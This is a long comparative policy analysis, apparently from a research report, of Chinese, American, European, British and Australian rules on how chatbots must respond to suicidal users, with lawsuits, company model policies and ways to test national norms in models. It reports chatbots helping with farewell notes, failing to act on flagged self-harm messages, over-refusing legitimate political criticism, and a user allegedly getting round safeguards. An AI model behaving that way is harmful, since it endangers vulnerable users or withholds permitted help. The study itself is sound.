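The regulator does not seem to have publicly explained the change. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) cites a Cyberspace Administration official on the aims of the rules, which include sound development and regulated application, but those aims are too general to explain the change. Geopolitechs interprets it as pragmatic, because the final text also relaxed other rigid requirements, such as a fixed annual audit of how providers handle minors' data.

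Cost is the likelier reason. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT (0.15% of users a week), a Chinese service with 10 million weekly users would need staff for about 15,000 takeovers a week. Daum's worry about privacy fits the final text less well, because it applies just as much to an unexpected call to the user's mother, and the regulator kept and widened the duty to make such calls. More users now have to name a contact, and a large financial loss now triggers a call for users of any age, which suggests a concern with fraud.

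In a less noticed change, the final text dropped the draft's requirement that the prepared reply include a way to get professional help. Encouraging the user to "seek help" is now enough, and neither version names a crisis line. A provider could therefore comply by suggesting that the user talk to a relative. That would be good advice for some users, but a user with psychosis also needs a clinician.

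### Age, time limits and penalties

Children get the strictest protection. Article 14 of the final text bans virtual relatives and virtual partners for all minors, whereas the draft would have let minors use emotional companions if a guardian agreed. Providers need a parent's or guardian's consent to offer any other companion service to a child under 14. Providers must also take effective measures to identify minors and move them into a "minor mode", in which guardians can receive safety alerts, see in general terms how the child uses the service and block particular characters. Users wrongly identified as minors can appeal.

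For older users, providers must give guidance and prominent safety warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. The regulator dropped the draft's ban on imitating these users' relatives.

Using age to identify vulnerable people misses most of those in crisis. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for relying on a single criterion of vulnerability and propose adding the user's mental state. A 35-year-old who believes that strangers are reading their thoughts would then qualify for special protection. But to apply this criterion, a provider would have to assess every user's mental state, which means more monitoring of private conversations.

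Other duties are meant to limit dependence on AI but could disrupt a conversation during a crisis. Article 18 requires providers to remind users who talk for more than two hours to watch the time, and to show users with signs of overdependence a conspicuous notice that an AI is producing the replies. It has no exception for users in danger. Someone who has just spent two hours explaining why they want to die may take the time reminder as a hint to leave.

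Article 19 creates a sharper conflict because it requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit, and forbids holding the user there by continuing the interaction. This sensibly protects users from apps that pressure them to stay, but a user who says goodbye may be suicidal. The provider can still contact somebody under Article 13, but it is unclear whether the model may ask one more question first.

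According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules set fines for violations where no other law sets a penalty. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. These fines are small for a large company, but under Article 30 the authorities can also order it to stop providing the service.

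Providers must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when they launch a companion service and when it passes 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how the service identifies users in extreme situations and how it intervenes. App stores must verify the assessment before they list the app. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, covers the companion rules alongside new ethics-review rules from the same spring. Latham & Watkins note that certain high-risk systems affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health now also need an expert review.

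### Socialist values and negative emotions

Chinese rules also cover training, where a model may learn how to frame despair. Article 11 of the companion rules requires training data to come from lawful sources and meet the requirements of the core socialist values. The draft also called for datasets that reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The final version dropped that phrase, which would have been the closest thing in the rules to an instruction about family duty, though a loose one.

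Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft with laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what sort of relationship to have with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach assumes users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. If Xin is right, the two countries' rules differ most on everyday companionship and least on users who are suicidal.

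Article 16's restriction on training data may matter more in a crisis than the clause on values. It requires providers to get a user's separate consent before they train a model on conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. The draft had required consent for all conversation data. Conversations about suicide are highly sensitive, so the ones that could best teach a model to recognise a real crisis are among the hardest to use. The restriction protects users, but it may leave developers relying on invented examples.

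In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration began a separate two-month campaign against online content that maliciously stirs up negative emotions. It targeted posts that set groups against each other, spread panic, provoke online abuse or indulge in pessimism, for instance by claiming that study or hard work is useless. The campaign concentrated on content published through social media, short videos and livestreams, and set no rule for how a chatbot should answer someone who despairs in private.

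No Chinese rule described here prescribes a framing for despair, such as cheering people up or avoiding blaming society. Chinese models might still respond in these ways, because a company might reuse filters built for public posts, or a model might learn from a Chinese internet from which moderators have removed much of the despair. Article 8 of the companion rules, which applies to what a chatbot writes, also bans content that incites "group antagonism" or runs counter to the core socialist values. A cautious developer might therefore steer the model away from telling the user in Chengdu that the hospital bills are an injustice, although a reply can acknowledge that the bills are crushing without inciting anybody. Only tests of the models can show whether developers have been that cautious.

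### Whether a general assistant counts

Most of these duties cover the user in Chengdu only if the chatbot is a companion service. The draft covered any AI product that simulates human personality and interacts emotionally with people. Singer and Sheehan observed that this could describe nearly every public chatbot, but they doubted that the regulator would impose such heavy duties on the whole industry.

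The final Article 2 is narrower and covers "continuous emotional interaction services", including emotional care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, knowledge question-and-answer, work assistants, education, research and other services "that do not involve continuous emotional interaction". Because of that last condition, calling a product an assistant may not exempt it.

People use the same AI for work and for companionship. China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) describes Zhang Dian, a 23-year-old doctoral student in Beijing who uses AI for study and daily tasks but also confides worries to it that he has never shared with family or friends. After a traffic accident in Alaska, he gave it his car rental contract and asked for practical advice and comfort. It is hard to tell when in that conversation a work assistant would become a companion service.

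Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, proposed a test for emotional interaction while the rules were still a draft. As Singer and Sheehan report it, an exchange qualifies if it meets two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, this recognition affects its output, and it replies in a "structured empathetic style". A good reply to "I am a burden" would probably meet all three in any product. But the final rules also require the interaction to be continuous, and a single message is not. Someone who wrote every night for a month would therefore have a better claim to protection than someone who wrote once, even though the person who wrote once may be in more danger.

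Dong and Wang likewise find the core concepts poorly defined and would combine a general definition with a list of examples. They would also separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. This distinction matters when one company trains a model and another builds a companion app on it, because the second may be the only one that knows who the user's emergency contact is.

Users abroad are probably outside the rules. Latham & Watkins point out that the 2023 measures expressly apply to foreign providers, while the companion rules don't mention them and so seem unlikely to cover them. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* interpreted the draft as excluding products aimed at overseas users, and the final text still covers only services to the public in China. Chinese rules therefore wouldn't entitle the user in Chicago to soothing words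 or a call to a relative when they talk to a Chinese model.

### How the companies responded

The largest companies withdrew features. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reported on 5 July that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were pulling user-created AI characters. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba followed on 15 July. Alibaba closed its service at once, while ByteDance gave users until 15 October to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app for AI characters.

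All three kept their general chatbots. The companies apparently took the rules to cover the characters and hoped that an assistant without them would count as an excluded service. If they are right, Article 13 does not require a crisis response when a user types "I am a burden" into Doubao today, and the provider's duties come mainly from the 2023 measures. Any further protection would depend on company policy, and DeepSeek, for example, had no public policy on self-harm in early 2026.

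The shutdown itself distressed some users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Others tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to different apps. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told the reporter that AI had filled a gap when she moved there for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Article 20 requires a provider that closes a service to give notice, but not to check on users who may take the loss badly. Zhang (2026) argues in *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI instead of only treating misuse superficially.

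No penalty under the companion rules seems to have become public by early December 2026. The earlier interventions that Sixth Tone lists concerned sexual content. MiniMax took its companion app Glow out of several app stores in 2023 because of pornographic material, and in June 2025 the Shanghai regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app, over suggestive content that harmed minors. Sexual content is easier to police than crisis response because an inspector can find it by opening the app. The inspector would need the conversation, the call log and a judgment about what should have happened to tell whether a provider called the right person about a suicidal user.

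## What Western laws, lawsuits and company policies require of a model

China has one national set of rules for companion services, while Western requirements vary by jurisdiction. California and New York require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. The European Union bans manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people but doesn't specify how a chatbot must reply, and Britain and Australia mainly regulate harmful content. None of these laws requires a company to contact a suicidal adult's family, as China's may. Much of what a Western chatbot does in a crisis therefore comes from lawsuits and companies' own policies.

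### A crisis line by law

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express them to a crisis service such as the 988 line. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. California also requires operators to publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they issued.

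A user who writes "I am a burden to my family" would not clearly trigger either law, because both depend on what the user expresses and this statement does not mention suicide. If the chatbot then asks about suicide and an adult user says yes, the operator has to give a crisis line but does not have to tell anyone. In China, giving the same answer to a companion service might lead to a call to the user's parents.

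SB 243 has a drafting problem much like the one in China's Article 8. The annual report must describe protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that phrase would bar a chatbot from asking a user directly about suicide. A court probably wouldn't read it that way, since SB 243 also requires operators to measure suicidal ideation by evidence-based methods, and clinicians do that largely by asking. But a cautious company might still keep its chatbot from asking users about suicide.

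California defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. The definition covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", but exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. New York's narrower definition focuses on sustained human-like relationships. California's probably covers ChatGPT, and the industry group TechNet objected that it could reach general models, according to *我们还是理性人吗?* (Are We Still Rational People?), a Fudan University report (Xin et al., 2026). The law is therefore more likely to require a crisis response from a general assistant in California than in China, where the largest companies removed their AI characters and kept their assistants.

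Californians injured by a violation of their state's law can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

Neither law covers the user in Chicago. Illinois passed its own law in August 2025, which bans anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law doesn't require a chatbot to refer a suicidal user anywhere. A general assistant probably isn't "offering therapy" when it comforts someone, but the boundary is unclear. California's AB 489 is milder. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws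 Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that it bars developers from implying that a licensed health professional provides the AI's output.

The user in Chicago may well see the 988 number anyway, because a company that has built a referral for California has little reason to switch it off in Illinois. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that 12 states had some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026.

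Federal law adds few requirements. Congress has passed no general rule on crisis response, though the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September 2025. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). California and New York still passed stricter chatbot laws in 2026.

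### Stricter rules for children

Both of the 2026 laws protect minors. California's, called Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September. Most of its duties start in July 2027.

Under California's SB 1119, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, or do both (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a stricter rule, in which operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The operator need not notify a parent if doing so would risk serious harm to the child, and it must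 tell the child about any notification. China's Article 13 has neither safeguard. California also requires an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations to tell a parent where practicable and keep the records for at least three years.

Adam's Law also limits how a chatbot may interpret a child's distress, which the Chinese rules do not. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device. A chatbot that tells a 15-year-old in Los Angeles "this sounds like depression" could therefore cause legal trouble for its operator. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romance, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, children are limited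 to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. These limits have no express exception for a child in danger.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's protections for minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. California statutes normally take effect on 1 January, so children could have neither those protections nor the new law's for the first half of 2027.

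New York's law starts on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, and prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors. Most are easy to defend, such as the bans on promoting suicide and on encouraging a child to keep secrets. Two others could get in the way of a good crisis response:

- A chatbot may not ask unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the minor wrote. Asking about suicide after "I am a burden" is arguably a direct response, but a company may prefer not to test the argument against the attorney general.
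- A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health that it acquired more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. If a child talks about wanting to die on Monday night, the chatbot apparently has to ignore it on Tuesday.

California's limit on chatbot memory exempts information that the operator needs to keep the child safe. New York's limit has no such exemption, although the state's earlier duty to detect and refer still applies. More generally, Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins.

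These laws will also affect adults. In New York, an operator must check a user's age before it offers the restricted features, so an adult who declines the check should get the version for children. California lets operators skip age checks if they give everyone most of the children's protections.

The penalties are larger than under the 2025 laws if a violation affects many children. California's public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order a company to destroy algorithms it trained on unlawfully obtained data.

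### Europe, Britain and Australia

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI that materially distorts people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, and AI that exploits vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act has no rule specifically for suicidal users. The bans cover any company, including a Chinese one, that puts a system on the EU market. National authorities enforce them with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

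Article 5 of the EU AI Act might prohibit a companion chatbot from making a suicidal user feel guilty for logging off, but it would not prohibit a chatbot from answering "I am a burden" with tips on time management. Despair is not among the vulnerabilities the article lists. A user with a long-standing mental illness may be covered under disability, but many people in a suicidal crisis have no diagnosable disorder and would have to rely on the article's ban on manipulation.

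Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers search services and services where users share content with each other. Companies that run them must reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages suicide, and keep children away from content that promotes suicide or self-harm. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom says the Act applies to chatbots that users create and share, and to AI tools that search the web. As passed, the Act did not cover private conversations with a chatbot that neither searched the web nor let users share content with each other. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap.

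Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 and that apply from March 2026. Companion chatbots must keep children away from sexual material and from content that promotes suicide or self-harm, which in practice requires some form of age check. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million.

These three regimes mainly specify what a chatbot must not do, so a company could largely comply by having its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide. A user in Berlin or Manchester therefore has a weaker legal claim to be referred to a crisis line than a user in Los Angeles, even though the maximum fines in Europe are far larger.

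### What the lawsuits ask for

A company that fears losing in court may change its product before any legislature acts. The best-known American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google for wrongful death, negligence and defective product design, among other claims.

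According to Xin and colleagues, the complaint alleged that the company designed its characters to pass as human and make teenagers dependent on them. It also alleged that when Sewell wrote about suicide, the company had no effective way to recognise the risk, did not interrupt the conversation, offered no crisis resources, told no guardian and did not hand him over to a human. China's draft rules later required safeguards that closely match those the complaint said were missing, including human takeover.

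In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, refused to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment, and let the product liability claims proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, along with four related cases. Xin and colleagues treat this as the first case of its kind in which a company bore real liability. That overstates the outcome, because no court decided whether the product was defective or whether it caused the death.

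*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a general assistant, ChatGPT. Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company did nothing effective in response. They also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count means little without context, since a chatbot also mentions suicide when it asks about it or gives a suicide hotline number. The number of flagged messages, if accurate, is stronger evidence because it suggests that detection worked and the later steps failed.

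OpenAI denies responsibility. It argues that Adam broke its terms of use by getting round its safeguards, had been seriously suicidal for years, and had found information about suicide elsewhere. The case was still in pre-trial proceedings in July 2026.

The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's policy in 2022 was to refuse to discuss self-harm and end the conversation, and that from May 2024 the company had ChatGPT keep talking. They present this change as a loosening of safety under commercial pressure. If a court accepted that argument on its own, companies would have a reason to make their chatbots end such conversations, which can leave a suicidal user feeling abandoned. The complaint's other allegations suggest a better remedy, which is for the chatbot to stay in the conversation and act on the warning signs.

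Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law, ABC News reported. Florida has sued the company separately, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*.

Cases against social media companies suggest how juries might respond. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had become addicted to them as a minor. Xin and colleagues point out that such cases rely heavily on evidence that adolescents' brains are still developing, so an adult would find it harder to win. In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

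### What the companies tell their models

Since its first version in May 2024, OpenAI's Model Spec has included instructions for responding to suicidal users. That version instructed the model to give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and offer crisis resources suited to their location, without changing the subject or leaving the conversation too early. The Raines object to a change from the same month, which they call a loosening of safety, but as written it was a deliberate choice about good care.

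OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including minimising harm, human agency and care. The foundation is faithfulness to what the user intends. These values can conflict when a suicidal user writes "stop giving me hotline numbers". Respect for the user's wishes is a reason to stop, but care may be a reason to try once more.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models addresses that conflict more directly. It tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk. Businesses that build on Claude can restrict it in many ways, but they cannot stop it from pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies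 on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

A written policy doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after a user who had disclosed suicidal thoughts refused it once. This seems to conflict with the constitution's condition about signs of risk. Anthropic could reply that Claude had already made the referral and kept asking about the user's safety, which the constitution arguably allows.

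OpenAI consulted its panel of clinicians, and Anthropic has worked with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Both companies also gave anonymised patterns from real conversations to Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, which used them to make the simulated users in its tests more realistic. Axios reports that Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Leading models had become much less likely to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the harmful material, and a regulator that counts referrals, as California will from 2027, would record those replies as successes.

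Users cannot enforce these policies directly, but the policies apply more widely than any of the laws. The Model Spec and the constitution cover users in Chicago, Manchester and Nairobi alike, and each company can rewrite its own document without a vote. Company policies can also become evidence in court, as OpenAI's earlier ones have in the Raine case.

### Individual choice against social values

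The table compares the main legal duties as of December 2026. The entries for China cover companion services.

| | China | California | New York | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Continuous emotional interaction services | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | AI companions; almost all chatbots for minors from January 2027 | AI systems on the EU market | Services for sharing content or searching |
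| Trigger | Extreme emotions; clear suicidal intent | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability | Illegal content; content harmful to children |
| Required reply | Soothe and encourage seeking help; intervene if intent is clear | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | None | None |
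| Notification | Guardian or emergency contact, at any age | None for adults; for children from July 2027, a parent alert or a direct helpline connection | None | None | None |
| Value requirements | Core socialist values | For children from July 2027: no simulated romance, excessive flattery or encouraged reliance | For minors from January 2027: no simulated relationship or flattery | No manipulation | None specific to chatbots |
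| Maximum penalty | 200,000 yuan; order to stop the service | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation; $15,000 per child under Adam's Law | $15,000 a day; $25,000 per violation of the law on minors | €35 million or 7% of turnover | £18 million or 10% of revenue |

The 2025 American laws support Xin's thesis that American law protects individual choice through procedure, while Chinese law embeds social values. SB 243 requires a chatbot to disclose that it is artificial only where a "reasonable person" would otherwise be misled, which assumes that informed adults can look after themselves. Xin also shows that lawmakers removed stronger provisions from SB 243 after industry opposed them. The first version banned unpredictable rewards that keep minors talking, and a later draft required outside audits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the ban on rewards.

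In the July report, Xin and colleagues argue that the assumption is false for adults as well. A label saying "this is an AI" corrects a mistaken belief, but someone who always knew they were talking to an AI can still grow dependent on it over months. They want companies to watch for signs of exclusive dependence, add cooling-off periods and bring in human support at moments of high risk. The argument is plausible for companionship but less so for a suicidal crisis, because a cooling-off period might leave the person with no one to talk to.

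The thesis fits the laws of late 2026 less well. Adam's Law and New York's law on minors reflect substantive views about what a relationship between a child and a machine should be. Their bans on simulated romance resemble China's ban on virtual partners for minors. Adam's Law also restores outside audits, at first only for large companies, and sets time limits stricter than SB 243's reminders. China moved in the other direction when it dropped the human takeover that was in its draft. Xin's comparison uses that draft and treats the takeover as a central difference.

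Xin's contrast also leaves out Western laws that override adults' choices. In Illinois, adults can't legally buy therapy from an AI, even if they fully understand what it is. The EU's ban on manipulation also applies to fully informed adults, although its purpose is to protect their ability to choose.

American legislators may hold back from regulating chatbots for adults more because of the constitution than because they believe users are rational. Xin notes that the First Amendment makes it hard for them to interfere with how software selects or produces words. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated platforms' curation of content as protected editorial judgement, but in 2025 a federal appeals court largely upheld California's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors. An American legislator who wanted to protect everybody from manipulative chatbots would therefore have good reason to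 start with children, while China's government faces no comparable limit.

The American and Chinese rules on crisis response are more alike than Xin's thesis suggests. Both are meant to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide and to direct users who disclose suicidal thoughts towards help, and neither specifies how a model should explain an adult's despair. Both also require reminders during long conversations. New York State Legislature's *Notifications* (2025) requires AI companions to repeat every three hours that the user is not talking to a human.

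The clearest remaining difference is whether the family is notified, and Xin is largely right about it. In China, the family of a suicidal adult ought to be told, while California and New York leave that decision to the adult. The difference is smaller for children, since California lets an operator choose between a parent and a helpline. If a user writes only "I am a burden", the law requires very little in either country, and the developer decides whether the model asks the question that could trigger the stronger duties.

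## What would count as a national norm inside a model

Only tests can show whether Chinese and American developers make different choices where the law leaves them free to choose, and a test needs a claim that could turn out to be false. The claim "Chinese models avoid talking about suicide" is too vague to test, because two testers who chose different models, languages or apps could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

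### A claim that could fail

A more useful version is that models from country X have norm N if:

- in a defined situation, they respond in way N more often than models from elsewhere do, in the same language and through the same kind of access;
- the pattern survives when testers repeat and reword the message;
- the models recognise the situation;
- the gap between countries is too large to put down to ordinary differences between companies.

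N might be "recommends outside help again after a suicidal user has declined it".

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) checks the second condition by putting each question to a model with ten random seeds, then in 30 wordings, and comparing how much the answers vary in each case with how much they vary between models. If rewording a question changes one model's answer as much as switching to another model does, there is no stable pattern to explain. The paper calls the variation between models "cultural signal", but it may not all be cultural, since models from two companies in the same city can differ too.

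*R1dacted* (2025), a study of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, calls censorship "global" if R1 and a set of reference models all refuse a topic, and "local" if only R1 does. The same distinction applies to crisis norms. If every model gives a suicidal user a hotline number, that norm isn't national. A behavior found only in DeepSeek's models may also not be a national norm, since it could be specific to the company.

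A gap between one Chinese chatbot and one American chatbot can have four sources, and isolating each takes a different comparison.

| Source of the gap | What it is | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer effect | A difference due to who built the model | Compare developers in one language |
| Language effect | A difference in one model's behaviour due to the language of the conversation | Put the same messages to one model in both languages |
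| Product layer | What the app adds around the model | Compare the app with the bare model, reached through the programming interface |
| Capability | One model understands the message less well | Ask the model to assess the message instead of answering it |

A lack of capability is the easiest thing to mistake for a norm. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated the two for political requests. Four Chinese models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anybody. When the researchers asked the same models to classify the requests, the three that never refused this task recognised such criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time, so an inability to recognise the difference doesn't explain the refusals. A crisis test could likewise ask a model, in a separate conversation, how much danger a message suggests.

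A model's capability also depends on the language. *DEPART* (2026) analysed scores on multilingual tests and found that 7% to 9% of the variation came from particular models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages. So a Chinese model that misses a hint in English may just be worse at English.

### Pretraining text

A country can influence a model's replies through the text the model learns from, the people and policies that shape its answers, legally required filters, and local deployment choices. Most of the evidence on these routes concerns politics, which is easier to test than how models respond to mental health crises.

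The best evidence on pretraining comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. They then trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. They also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

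State media's share can be much higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that it makes up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Fortune (2026) notes that no evidence shows Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models. It didn't need to, because those companies train on the same public web.

This route therefore mostly creates a language effect, which can appear in any developer's model. It would create a developer effect only if Chinese developers used noticeably different text. Chinese writing about family duty could shift a crisis reply in the same way, but that is an inference from the political results.

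### Raters and written policies

Raters from different cultures disagree about what is safe. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that culture matters to these judgments even in general safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. Developers can also use such differences deliberately. For *CARE* (2025), researchers collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to make models more culturally aware.

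It is less clear that raters have given Chinese models a Chinese outlook. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a survey that researchers use to compare national values. By default, most models' answers were closest to those of the United States. The models had trouble matching China even when told to, although two of them were DeepSeek's. If Chinese raters had strongly shaped the general values of DeepSeek's models, those models should have matched China easily.

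Company policy seems to matter more than nationality. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then had each model judge how favourable its own description was. The judgements varied with the language and the developer's region, but also between companies in the same country. Google's model rated figures associated with progressive values more favourably, while xAI's favoured those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model seemed to suit the domestic market and Alibaba's an international one. The study didn't try to identify causes, but nationality can't explain a difference between two companies from the same country.

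### Filters required by law

Chinese law requires companies to restrict political content, so a national norm should be easiest to find in answers about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the others refused at most 2.8%. Refusal rates differed much more between Chinese and foreign models than between Chinese and English versions of the questions put to the same model. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was also smaller on less sensitive questions, which fits a legal cause better than general caution or weak ability. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that regulation was the cause. The Chinese model that refused least was a version released before the 2023 rules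 took effect, but its academic origins might also explain its openness.

Liu and colleagues changed only the cities and the word for the government in each request. Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of those about a foreign democracy. American models refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy, so Chinese law can't be the whole explanation.

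Some of these restrictions are probably in the models themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the restrictions in DeepSeek R1 persist across languages and carry over to models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). They would therefore remain in a downloaded copy of R1. But this evidence is about political censorship, not replies to people in despair.

### Local deployment choices

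A company can also change what users see in one market without changing the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven American systems through their apps and their programming interfaces. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points lower in the apps, and adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions did not close the gap. The systems' rankings in the apps and the programming interfaces were only moderately correlated (0.52).

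The difference between the app and the programming interface can be far larger when a user is in trouble. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial beliefs and found that ChatGPT-4o recommended outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the programming interface. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the programming interface, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. The study covered only 14 scenarios, but a gap as large as ChatGPT-4o's could easily hide a difference between countries.

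Chinese apps add their own layers of filtering to the model. Pan and Xu found that some services shut down and delete whole conversations, which a test through the programming interface would miss. Anyone comparing a Chinese app with an American model tested without its app therefore risks mistaking the Chinese app's filters for a Chinese norm.

### Whether a language carries a culture

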